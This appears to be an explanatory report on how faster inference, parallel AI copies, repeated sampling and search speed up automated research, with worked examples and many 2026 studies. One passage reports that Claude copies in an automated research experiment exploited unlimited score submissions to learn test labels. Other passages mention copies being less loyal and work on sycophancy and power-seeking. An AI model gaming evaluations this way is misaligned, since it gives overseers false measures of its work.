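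A hypothetical chip might take 18 months of thinking, 6 months of simulation on ordinary computers and 3 months in a factory. Instant thinking would cut the total from 27 months to 9, making the project 3 times faster. Running the simulations on much faster computers could bring the speedup close to 9 times, but the factory would still take 3 months because each wafer goes through a long series of steps in order. A fast designer could still save time by catching a mistake before manufacture, which would avoid a second factory run.

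Laboratory science can gain much less from speed. Suppose the battery AI needs ten rounds of week-long tests, each planned from the results of the last, and spends a day planning each round. The project takes 80 days, and instant planning would reduce that only to 70. More test benches would allow more tests per round, but each round would still take a week.

One researcher said in an interview that robotics, protein folding and fusion control all need data from the real world, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with the thinking available. The researcher suggested using that thinking to build laboratories that give faster feedback. If the battery AI invented a sensor that detected electrolyte decay after one day instead of seven, ten rounds of testing would take 10 days instead of 70, which would save much more time than faster planning could.

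Mathematics benefits most, since a proof may require nothing but thought. Any other work is mostly calculation and computer checking, which don't speed up just because the model does. If calculation and checking take 1% of the original time, thinking 100 times faster still makes the work about 50 times faster. People may need much longer to understand the proof, but the AI can start on the next problem in the meantime.

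### How fast models run, and what speed costs

People read about 4 to 7 tokens per second, according to *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on faster communication between chips. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the standard speed of Claude Opus 5 as 52.8 tokens per second, roughly 8 to 13 times human reading speed. Ultrafast's 750 tokens per second is more than 100 times reading speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports that Cerebras has served Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens per second.

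These ratios don't measure how much faster the models think, because a model may write thousands of tokens to work out something a chemist sees at a glance, or may need only one sentence to answer a question that would take the chemist a day.

In late 2026, a customer can typically get up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $40 per million output tokens, or $80 in fast mode. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at $50, or $100 in fast mode. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, the company now also offers a still faster service, Ultrafast, for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

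The premium for speed has fallen quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic charged six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speed-up on Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Customers didn't always get the full speed-up. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* found that Opus 4.6's fast mode had dropped from over 100 tokens per second to about 70, compared with about 40 in standard mode.

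Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a service that runs the same model faster, with no change in its capabilities. The service mainly shortens the time spent writing an answer, not the wait before the first token, so it helps less when a long document needs only a one-word reply.

An instance that writes 2.5 times as many tokens per hour, at twice the price per token, costs 5 times as much per hour to run. For the same money, the battery AI could run five standard copies, which would screen compounds twice as fast as the single fast instance if they divided the work perfectly. But the fast instance would finish the electrolyte problem in 40% of the normal time, while the five copies would save no time on it.

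### Memory, communication and batches

The main limit on a model's speed is usually how fast its chips can read their memory, because generating each token requires reading the weights again. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple upper bound for a single reply:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / size of the weights

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* works through an example of a model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. Hardware that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second can read them all about 14 times a second, which limits it to about 14 tokens per second and leaves its arithmetic circuits idle more than 99% of the time. Storing each weight in 4 bits would raise the limit to about 57 tokens per second, but that changes the weights and brings back some competence risk.

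Splitting the model across four chips has the same effect on speed without changing the weights, since each chip reads only a quarter of them. But the chips must combine their results at every layer. Cerebras notes that each extra chip makes this exchange slower while leaving less work for each chip, so beyond some point, adding chips makes a single reply slower.

Amdahl's law applies here too. If communication between chips takes a fifth of the time per token, faster memory can never make the model more than 5 times as fast. *LIMINAL* (2025) modelled systems of 128 chips and found that two to four times the bandwidth of HBM3, a common type of memory for AI chips, would greatly increase the speed for each user. Further increases would help less and less, because the chips would spend a larger share of their time waiting for one another.

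Cerebras reduces both problems by making one chip from an entire silicon wafer. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory beside its processors, which can read it at 21 million gigabytes per second. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras puts different layers on different wafers and passes only the intermediate results between them.

Speed also depends on the batch size, because a chip can read the weights once and use them for many replies. In the *Hitchhiker's Guide* example, four chips write one 512-token reply in 9 seconds. They can write 32 replies together in 15 seconds, which raises output per second 19-fold, or 128 in 45 seconds, which raises it about 26-fold. Each reply takes longer in a larger batch, partly because the chips must also read a separate record of every conversation.

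A provider that wants fast replies therefore has to share each reading of the weights among fewer customers and charge each of them more. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that, in a simplified model, the fastest possible service would cost only about three times as much per token as the cheapest, but adds that this is unrealistic and that costs vary much more in practice.

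An AI with a fixed number of chips faces the same choice. The four chips in the example could run one battery AI at 57 tokens per second, or 128 copies at about 11 tokens per second each. The single instance would be five times as fast as each copy but would produce 96% less output in total.

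## What more copies add to research

On the same four chips, 128 copies of the battery AI would screen a list of compounds about 25 times as fast as a single fast instance. Research benefits less from extra copies, because several may have the same idea.

### Ideas found twice

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing everything twice. The same isn't guaranteed for research, as the economist Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two teams may do the same work, as when two copies of the battery AI invent the same electrolyte additive. A second blueprint for the same algorithm is worth almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first.

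*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents repeating each other's work on libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Agent A added a check for duplicate attribute names, which raised the best score to 8.74. Two minutes later, Agent B submitted an almost identical change, including a helper function with the same name, and also scored 8.74. Both then wrote the same checks on reserved prefixes and scored 9.79. The agents shared notes, and one had claimed the second job there, but the other had last read the notes before the claim appeared. In 13 minutes, they built two features twice, and the second versions did not improve the score.

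As the number of copies grows, they can quickly start repeating each other's work. Suppose the battery AI could find 20 good ideas about electrolytes this month, and each copy finds one at random. Ten copies will find about 8 different ideas between them, 20 copies about 13, and 100 copies nearly all 20. Another hundred copies would add almost nothing until the first results suggested new ideas. Copies that think alike would find fewer ideas, since they would tend to choose the same ones. Copies would find more if they could first divide the field into 20 areas with one idea in each.

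### The parallel exponent

Economists call this crowding "stepping on toes", and forecasters measure it with the parallel exponent, λ. If N researchers work at the same time, their effective research input is N^λ. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the input when λ = 1, while extra researchers add nothing when λ = 0. The table shows how many times larger the effective input becomes.

| λ | Twice the researchers | 1,000 times | 10 million times |
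|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 4 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 16 | 630 |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 45 | 7,100 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 10 million |

In an online exchange, one forecaster gave 0.4 as a best guess and said there might be a case for values as low as 0.2. Greenblatt tested 0.4 by converting numbers of researchers into speed. At that value, 1,000 researchers are worth 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which Greenblatt found fairly reasonable. But they are also worth one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which seemed crazy to Greenblatt for the staff of a company like OpenAI. Greenblatt's own best guess was about 0.55 for the changes in staff size that are likely to matter, with 0.4 still plausible.

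Greenblatt's example suggests that λ may change with the size of the group, and that going from one researcher to 100 helps more than the formula implies. The two forecasters may also have meant different things by λ. Greenblatt was comparing more researchers with faster ones, while 0.4 may also reflect a shortage of computing power for experiments.

The value of λ affects whether the battery AI should use its four chips to run one fast instance or 128 slow copies. On research that is all thinking, the fast instance is worth five slow copies because it runs five times as fast. At λ = 0.4, the 128 copies together are worth about seven copies working without any overlap, which makes them slightly better than the fast instance. At 0.55 they are worth 14, which makes them much better. If λ is below about one-third, the AI should choose the fast instance.

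### Where the estimates come from

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces λ to a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the level of technology and N the number of researchers, the model can take the form

growth rate of A = constant × N^λ / A^β

where β is the difficulty exponent, which measures how much harder each further improvement is to find.

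The ratio of λ to β is easier to estimate from historical data than λ itself. When technology grows at a steady percentage rate, N^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of N equals β times the growth rate of A. Suppose research input grows by 20% a year and technology by 30%. Then λ is 1.5 times β, which fits a λ of 0.9 and a β of 0.6, but also a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.2. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress 87% faster if λ is 0.9, but only 23% faster if it is 0.3.

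To separate the two exponents, researchers need cases where the number of people changed but the difficulty of the work did not. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* links to a meta-regression, a statistical analysis that pools many published estimates of the stepping-on-toes effect. Those estimates are for people, whose training and experience differ, so the effect may not be the same size for copies of one model.

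The historical data also cover a narrow range of research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, or about 36-fold in total. Some takeoff scenarios increase the number of researchers ten-million-fold.

The same paper calculates what could happen if AIs did the most easily divided research first, leaving each further researcher with work that is harder to share. In one version, ten million times as many researchers raise productivity growth from 1.5% a year to about 20%, or 13-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A constant λ of only 0.16 would give the same increase, while a constant λ of 0.55 would give an increase of about 7,000-fold. Data covering a 36-fold increase in researchers can't rule out either result, since λ could stay at 0.55 throughout that range and fall steeply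 afterwards.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell thinks it is a mistake to use a constant λ for very large groups, because any constant λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell gives the counterexample of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

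Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever lets people or AIs divide research, coordinate it and put the results back together. For the robot factory, it might be a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once. For AI, Trammell's example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. In its simplest form, the model is

effective research input = the smaller of (research input available, research input that current tools can use)

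If current tools can coordinate at most 10,000 copies of the battery AI, a million copies achieve no more than 10,000 do. With a constant λ of 0.55 and no ceiling, a million would achieve about 13 times as much. Real groups probably approach the ceiling gradually, as more copies duplicate work or wait for one another.

Trammell gives two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. One is serial depth, the number of steps that must be done in order. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten that sequence. An AI can't avoid this limit by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and a store large enough to hold them would be too big for light to cross in the age of the universe.

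The other reason is coordination. A million researchers need a million plans that don't overlap too much, and they have to learn from and combine one another's results. Better tools can raise the number of researchers that are useful at once, but inventing those tools also takes research.

Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose each doubling of technology lets us run four times as many AI researchers, but also makes ideas harder to find, so that technology needs twice the effective research input to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

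- If the tools can also handle four times as many researchers, the ceiling never matters and progress accelerates as it does in the standard models.
- If the tools can handle three times as many, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If the tools can handle only twice as many, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, however many more researchers the chips could run. Automation may have raised that rate, but it doesn't keep rising.

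Trammell believes that in the past researchers were usually scarcer than the means of coordinating them. If so, the ceiling has seldom had any effect, and historical data would show little sign of it. That makes the argument hard to refute with the evidence economists normally use, but it also means nobody knows where the ceiling is. The robot factory is convincing evidence that a ceiling exists at any given moment, but it gives no reason to expect a limit of a thousand copies rather than a billion.

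### How copies differ from colleagues

AI copies have some advantages over people that should raise the ceiling. A new instance can start with everything an experienced one knows, because it has the same weights and can receive the same notes. Copies can also share code, experiment logs and data without years of education. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together when AIs replace humans. Trammell also presumes that AIs, unlike human researchers, won't leave to start rival companies, and some growth models suggest that this alone would advance technology a great deal. Copies with the self-referring goals that Salib described might be less loyal.

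The main disadvantage of copies is that they share biases. Trammell says that even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. These shared biases make a vote among copies less reliable and lead the copies to propose the same experiments.

Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human teams, because developers can train a neural network in different directions more easily than they can change a person. For the battery AI, a gain from that variety would no longer be a same-algorithm gain, because each differently trained version would be a new algorithm to test.

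### How to measure the limit

To find the limit, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time. One suitable problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers would record how much progress each group made and the group size at which additional agents mostly repeated work or got in one another's way. They could then improve the coordination tools and see how much that size changed.

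The fixed problem and the fixed time both matter. If a laboratory adds agents month after month and progress slows, the agents may be crowding one another, or they may have used up the easy improvements. Groups that start from the same program have the same improvements available, so differences in their progress are better evidence about crowding.

Trammell's paper on the full model also suggests reviewing the improvements already made to NanoGPT. If most of them work separately, a large group could have found them all at once. If most work only in combination with earlier ones, even a very large group would have had to find them one after another.

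### Nine copies of Claude

The best-known experiment with copies doing research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AIs more capable than themselves, and the researchers simulated this with two small models. The weaker model, with half a billion parameters, labelled examples with some mistakes. The copies had to find the best way to train the stronger model, which was eight times as large, using only those labels. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

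The score, called performance gap recovered, compares the student with two reference points:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75. A score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

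Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 within five days. Together they worked 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per copy per hour. Each had its own computing environment, but they posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code.

The comparison favours the copies in two ways. They could invent new methods, while the two people tuned existing ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which they sometimes abused. For example, a copy could learn the correct label for a test question by changing its answer and checking whether the score rose. The researchers tried to close such loopholes, but the copies kept finding new ones. Still, the best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems that the copies had not used to develop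 it, so its success did not come only from exploiting the original test.

Making the work useful at full scale was harder. Wen and colleagues used another of the copies' methods, which had scored 0.78, to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production system. The best version gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not extract a strong enough signal from the larger model, and that a better way of questioning it might have helped.

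The experiment shows that a group of copies can do useful research on a problem with a clear score. It gives no estimate of λ, because the researchers never changed the number of copies. The published results fit two possibilities. One copy might have needed all 800 hours, or 33 days, to reach 0.97, in which case nine copies worked nine times as fast as one and λ was 1. Or one lucky copy might have found the method in five days without any help, in which case the other eight added nothing.

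### Changing the number of copies

Several studies from 2026 vary the size of the group. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work in an organisation. One instance acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, all with the same weights. The table shows how well the organisation did with different limits on hiring.

| Task | Alone | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
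|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Mathematical olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Hard software repairs | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Research and engineering, up to 12 hours (EdgeBench) | 18.5% | 19.2% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

EdgeBench is the closest of these to research, with open-ended problems on which an agent can keep improving its best result. Single agents started fastest, because the organisations first had to plan and hire. After about 24 minutes, organisations with up to two or four hires moved ahead and stayed ahead, but only by about a point. Those with up to eight hires ended slightly below a single agent. Organisations helped much more on the professional tasks, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that groups do best on work that divides easily.

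Most of the gain came from doing more work rather than from collaboration. Zarov and colleagues had a single agent write as much text as the organisation of eight. This recovered about four-fifths of the organisation's advantage on the benchmarks where it had done better than one agent, but the single agent took about three times as long as the organisation. Eight agents that never communicated, with another instance choosing the best answer, had about the same average score as the organisation but took nearly twice as long.

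Even these modest gains may depend on training. Two other models, which had not been trained in this system, each did worse with eight hires than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Training a model to cooperate is a kind of parallelization technology, but it changes the weights. The battery AI could adopt better forums and instructions without the risk that comes with changing its weights.

Results for other small groups also depend on the task. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four working in parallel on four optimisation problems. The four agents raised the average best score by 21% on a programming-contest puzzle but brought no gain on improving the training of a small language model. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) used one, three, five or seven agents to look for gaps in existing research. The best gap they found was about equally good regardless of the number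 of agents. But the system kept only gaps on which several agents agreed, so it may have discarded unusual ideas that extra agents could contribute.

Copies help more when each has its own equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents, each with its own physical robot, wrote robot control programs and copied successful methods from one another. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly shortened the time to a reliable program. A battery laboratory might see a similar speedup if it bought a test bench for every new copy, but if it added only copies, they would have to wait for the existing benches.

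Tests of large groups are rare because they are expensive. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports more than 8,000 agent runs, with teams of up to 100 agents. On one task, a team of 100 needed 140 high-end GPUs for 12 hours. The researchers therefore tried teams of 16 or more on only four tasks, with one to five runs at each size. They also had to change the forum where agents posted. Teams of up to ten saw an index of every post, but a forum with 64 or 100 agents held thousands of posts, so its index listed only the newest 100 and any that an agent had not read. Comparing ten agents with 100 therefore partly compares two ways of coordinating them, and Trammell wants to measure the effect of coordination separately.

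By far the largest group worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced the final proof. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the run took four days and would have cost a customer several million dollars.

This shows that 10,000 agents can work on one problem, but not how much the last 9,000 contributed. Suppose they all worked for the full four days and that a single agent could eventually have found the proof. That agent would have needed about five months if λ = 0.4, about 21 months if λ = 0.55, and about 110 years if λ = 1. Repeating the run with 100 agents would show a lot about which value is closest, but the agents would have to work without seeing the existing proof.

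### Whether different directions help

If copies waste effort because they think alike, the obvious remedy is to make them try different things. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports evidence that language models' ideas cluster in a few narrow areas, and warns that adding more agents may not solve this.

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine copies. They gave each copy in one team a different, deliberately vague research direction, and gave the other team no directions. The copies without directions soon crowded onto a few kinds of method, such as having the student learn from its own answers. The team with directions improved much faster and ended with a higher score. When the researchers had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, the list was skewed towards a few approaches, and the copies that used it did much worse. Further rounds of sampling and debate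 reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

A follow-up from August 2026 makes the remedy look less dependable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to correct bad behaviour in small models. The copies' ideas converged strongly. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic approach.

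Chen and colleagues then tested different starting points on one problem, making a model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Seven teams of five copies started with no human idea, seven with one idea shared by all the copies, and seven with a different idea for each copy. The teams with five ideas began with more variety, equivalent to about 3.7 equally common kinds of method, against 2.8 for the teams with one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the run, all the teams had narrowed to the equivalent of about 1.3 kinds, out of a possible eight. The human ideas didn't improve the results in either case, and the teams without them finished slightly ahead.

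Differences between the two experiments might explain this. The copies in the follow-up could see a ranking of every method so far and were free to abandon their starting idea, so they may have switched to the approach that was winning. That convergence would be wasteful only if a better approach existed. The follow-up is also the stronger test of assigned directions because it had seven teams of each type instead of one.

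Other results from the follow-up leave the question open. Across ten kinds of bad behaviour, teams made about 80% of their eventual progress in the first quarter of the run, while their variety changed only slightly. They may have slowed down later because they had used up the easy improvements. In another test, Chen and colleagues allowed copies to try only ideas that a separate AI judged surprising. The best result on sycophancy rose from 23% to 34% of the possible improvement, but the best result on power-seeking stayed at 41%. When the researchers removed the shared forum, the result on sycophancy fell from 23% to 17%. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than six percentage points.

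Giving agents lasting roles has produced more consistent gains than giving them different starting ideas. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three ways of organising agents that write fast programs for GPUs. Programs from agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles took 1.3% to 33.9% less time to run than those from agents that only shared experience. Agents with both also beat agents working separately in all seven comparisons. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents improving the training of a small language model formed three teams, for its architecture, training schedule and optimiser. They needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. The teams ran more experiments at once, but they also chose better ones, since they needed fewer in total.

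*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* takes another approach, in which agents periodically discard their session histories. Agents that kept their histories slowed down even when they could communicate, and thirty more proposals from each improved the result by only 1.4%. On one problem, the team that discarded its histories finished 15% ahead of agents working separately, which were still improving.

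Roles and fresh starts don't change the weights, so the battery AI could use both without giving up its algorithm. Letting one copy draw up the list of directions would be less safe, since Claude's own list was skewed. The AI could instead base the divisions on something external, such as the battery's components, by assigning each group of copies one component and keeping the group on it even after another group took the lead.

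## What more computing per problem adds when the model stays the same

The battery AI could use all its chips on a single hard problem, such as finding an additive that stops one electrolyte from decaying, instead of running copies that work on different parts of a project. Without changing its weights, it can either make many independent attempts and keep the best, or follow one line of thought for longer, testing possible next steps and backing up when they fail.

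### Many attempts at one problem

Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves the problem. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
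| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and about 300 give a 95% chance. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that repetition helps most when the chance per attempt is neither tiny nor close to 100%. Going from one attempt to ten adds 55 percentage points when that chance is 10%, but only about one point when it is 0.1% or 99%.

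Attempts can be independent even though they come from the same weights, because the model chooses its words partly at random each time. But a misconception in the weights lowers p, the chance of success, for every attempt. If the battery AI always attributes the decay to the wrong chemical reaction, p may be zero.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how much repeated attempts could improve the results of models of that time. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system then available repaired 43% with a single attempt. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from solving 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The eight models of the older Pythia family solved none of those problems, even with 10,000 attempts at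 each. Their chance of success per attempt was not necessarily zero, though. If it were 0.03% on some problem, all 10,000 attempts would still fail about one time in 20.

### Why steady progress takes ever more attempts

Estimating how many problems repeated attempts will solve from a model's average success rate gives much too high an answer, because a set of problems usually contains both easy and hard ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that succeeds in 27% of its attempts at problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The model's actual success rates on each problem give only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

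Suppose the battery AI has 500 problems, 100 at each of five levels of difficulty. Its chance of solving a problem per attempt is 1 in 10 at the easiest level, 1 in 100 at the next, and so on down to 1 in 100,000. Ten attempts at each problem solve about 76 of them, 100 attempts solve 174, 1,000 solve 274 and 10,000 solve 373. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 100 solved problems, so progress looks steady on a chart whose horizontal axis runs 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000. However, going from 76 to 174 solved problems takes 90 more attempts per problem, and going from 274 to 373 takes 9,000 more.

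Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For any one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially as k increases. But if the set includes enough problems that the model has only a very small chance of solving on each attempt, the average failure rate eventually falls only in proportion to k^−b, where b depends on how common those problems are. If b is 0.3, each halving of the average failure rate takes about ten times as many attempts.

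The exception they found supports the explanation. When other researchers repeatedly tried to trick several models into giving harmful answers, success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any such power law. Every prompt eventually worked on that model, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the average down.

### Recognising a correct answer

A correct answer among 10,000 attempts is useful only if the AI can pick it out. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 attempts at each MATH problem, at least one attempt was right on 82.9% of the problems. With 10,000 attempts, that share rose to 98.4%. But when the researchers chose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best result rose only from 40.5% with 100 attempts to 41.4% with 10,000. Majority voting picks the wrong answer when a particular mistake is more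 common than the right answer, which can also happen in a vote among copies.

An imperfect checker also limits how much extra attempts can help. Aksu's odds rule gives the chance that an accepted answer is right. Iyengar shows that if the AI submits an accepted answer chosen at random, its success rate on a problem can't exceed that chance, however many attempts it makes.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones, the chance of ending with a right answer has a ceiling of about 50%, because accepted wrong answers are about as common as right ones. A hundred attempts reach 44%, so unlimited computing adds only about six points more. A checker that accepts just 0.1% of wrong answers raises the ceiling to 91%, while one that accepts 5% lowers it to 17%. On a problem this hard, a better checker can therefore help more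 than any amount of extra computing.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programming benchmarks whose tests pass some faulty programs. Once they counted the harm done by wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often fewer than 10. They concluded that no number of attempts would let a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one on such benchmarks. Iyengar adds that tests accept a larger share of the wrong programs written by more capable models, presumably because those mistakes are subtler. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but they may still need better tests than their predecessors did.

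Asking more AI judges may not solve the problem either. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judges. Proof checkers, timers and laboratory tests don't share a model's errors, but laboratory tests can be slow. If each one takes a week, ten test benches need ten weeks to check 100 attempts.

### Longer thinking and search

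Independent attempts don't reuse the steps that earlier ones got right. Suppose an electrolyte problem takes ten steps and the AI gets each step right 63% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds about 1% of the time, so 100 attempts, or 1,000 steps of work, give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the AI could immediately recognise a correct step, it could try each step up to three times. It would then have a 59% chance of solving the problem in at most 30 steps of work. With up to four tries per step, it would have an 83% chance in at most 40.

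The saving depends on having a checker for unfinished work, which is harder to build than one for final answers. Real checkers are imperfect but still help. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) compares methods on MATH with a budget of 64 calls to a checker. Choosing the highest-scoring of several complete solutions gave 42.4% accuracy, and majority voting gave 44.6%. Beam search, which extends several partial solutions and repeatedly keeps the most promising, reached 51.8%. The paper's method, which checks more often where the next step is hardest to choose, reached 55.2% with an average of 45 calls.

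A model can also search without a separate checker by thinking longer, reconsidering what it has written and trying another approach. This can raise the chance of success above that of a short attempt, so the p in the formula is not fixed for a given model. But a model that thinks longer can also repeat itself without making progress. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) treats frequent use of words such as "wait" as a sign that a model's extended reasoning has become unproductive. An earlier method inserted the same word to make models continue.

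Longer thinking also delays the answer, whereas independent attempts can run side by side.

### Chess programs with more time

Chess programs provide the longest record of what search can do. The Elo scale measures players' strength: a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of about 64%, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) studied programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. The programs also improved over those years, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of computing power.

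In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) ran a cleaner test, giving one trained network different amounts of search. The network scored 1,658 when it played its first choice without searching, 2,456 with 100 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000. Those 100,000 searches took an estimated five seconds or less per move. The table compares these gains with figures from *Useful data*, a page kept by the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program.

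| Program and starting point | Increase in computing | Points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun's network, 100 searches per move | 10 times | 469 | 141 |
| Braun's network, 1,000 searches | 10 times | 189 | 57 |
| Braun's network, 10,000 searches | 10 times | 137 | 41 |
| Stockfish, 10-second games | 8 times | 393 | 131 |
| Stockfish, 60-second games | 8 times | 218 | 73 |

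The drop after the first row is much larger than the uncertainty in the ratings, but the drop from 189 to 137 could be chance. Braun also ran more searches at once with the larger budgets, which can make each search less useful. The Stockfish figures are old. In *SMP SF Formula*, a discussion among chess programmers, Jouni dates the 60-second figures to before Stockfish adopted a neural network. But other programs show the same pattern. In an amateur's experiment with Houdini 3, a 2013 program, the first doubling of search added 303 points and the eleventh added 79.

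Part of the decline may come from chess itself. When Stockfish had eight times as long as an identical copy in the 60-second games, it lost only 5 games in 1,000 but drew 434. If careful play by both sides leads to a draw, extra strength can't always produce a win. Battery research may not have such a limit, so its returns could last longer.

Stockfish also gained less from more processors than from faster ones. In the 60-second games, running the search on eight processor threads at once gained 179 points, while letting one thread run eight times as long gained 218. Parallel search captured about 82% of the gain from the same increase in serial computing, though eight threads are very few compared with a large group of AI agents.

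A better chess program can play as well as an older one in much less time. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in 10-second games, and about 16 times as long in 60-second games. These time ratios are more informative than the rating gap, which depends on the openings. With 60 seconds each, version 17 leads by 164 rating points from deliberately lopsided openings and by 72 from ordinary ones.

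Braun's small network, which had a thirteenth as many parameters as the full network, scored 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, slightly below the full network's 2,925 with 1,000. Even if each of the full network's searches took 13 times as much computing, the full network would have scored higher with less than a seventh of the total computing.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

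Some research problems have a clear score, although research as a whole has no Elo scale. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half.

In July 2026, METR used the contest to introduce an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more improvement than an agent for the same total cost. Below that budget the agent achieves more, because agents usually gain more at first but slow down sooner.

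To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. METR also had an AI judge estimate the work behind other records, then raised the judge's estimates to fit the contributors' accounts. The result was about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost barely changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a difficulty exponent near zero, though METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

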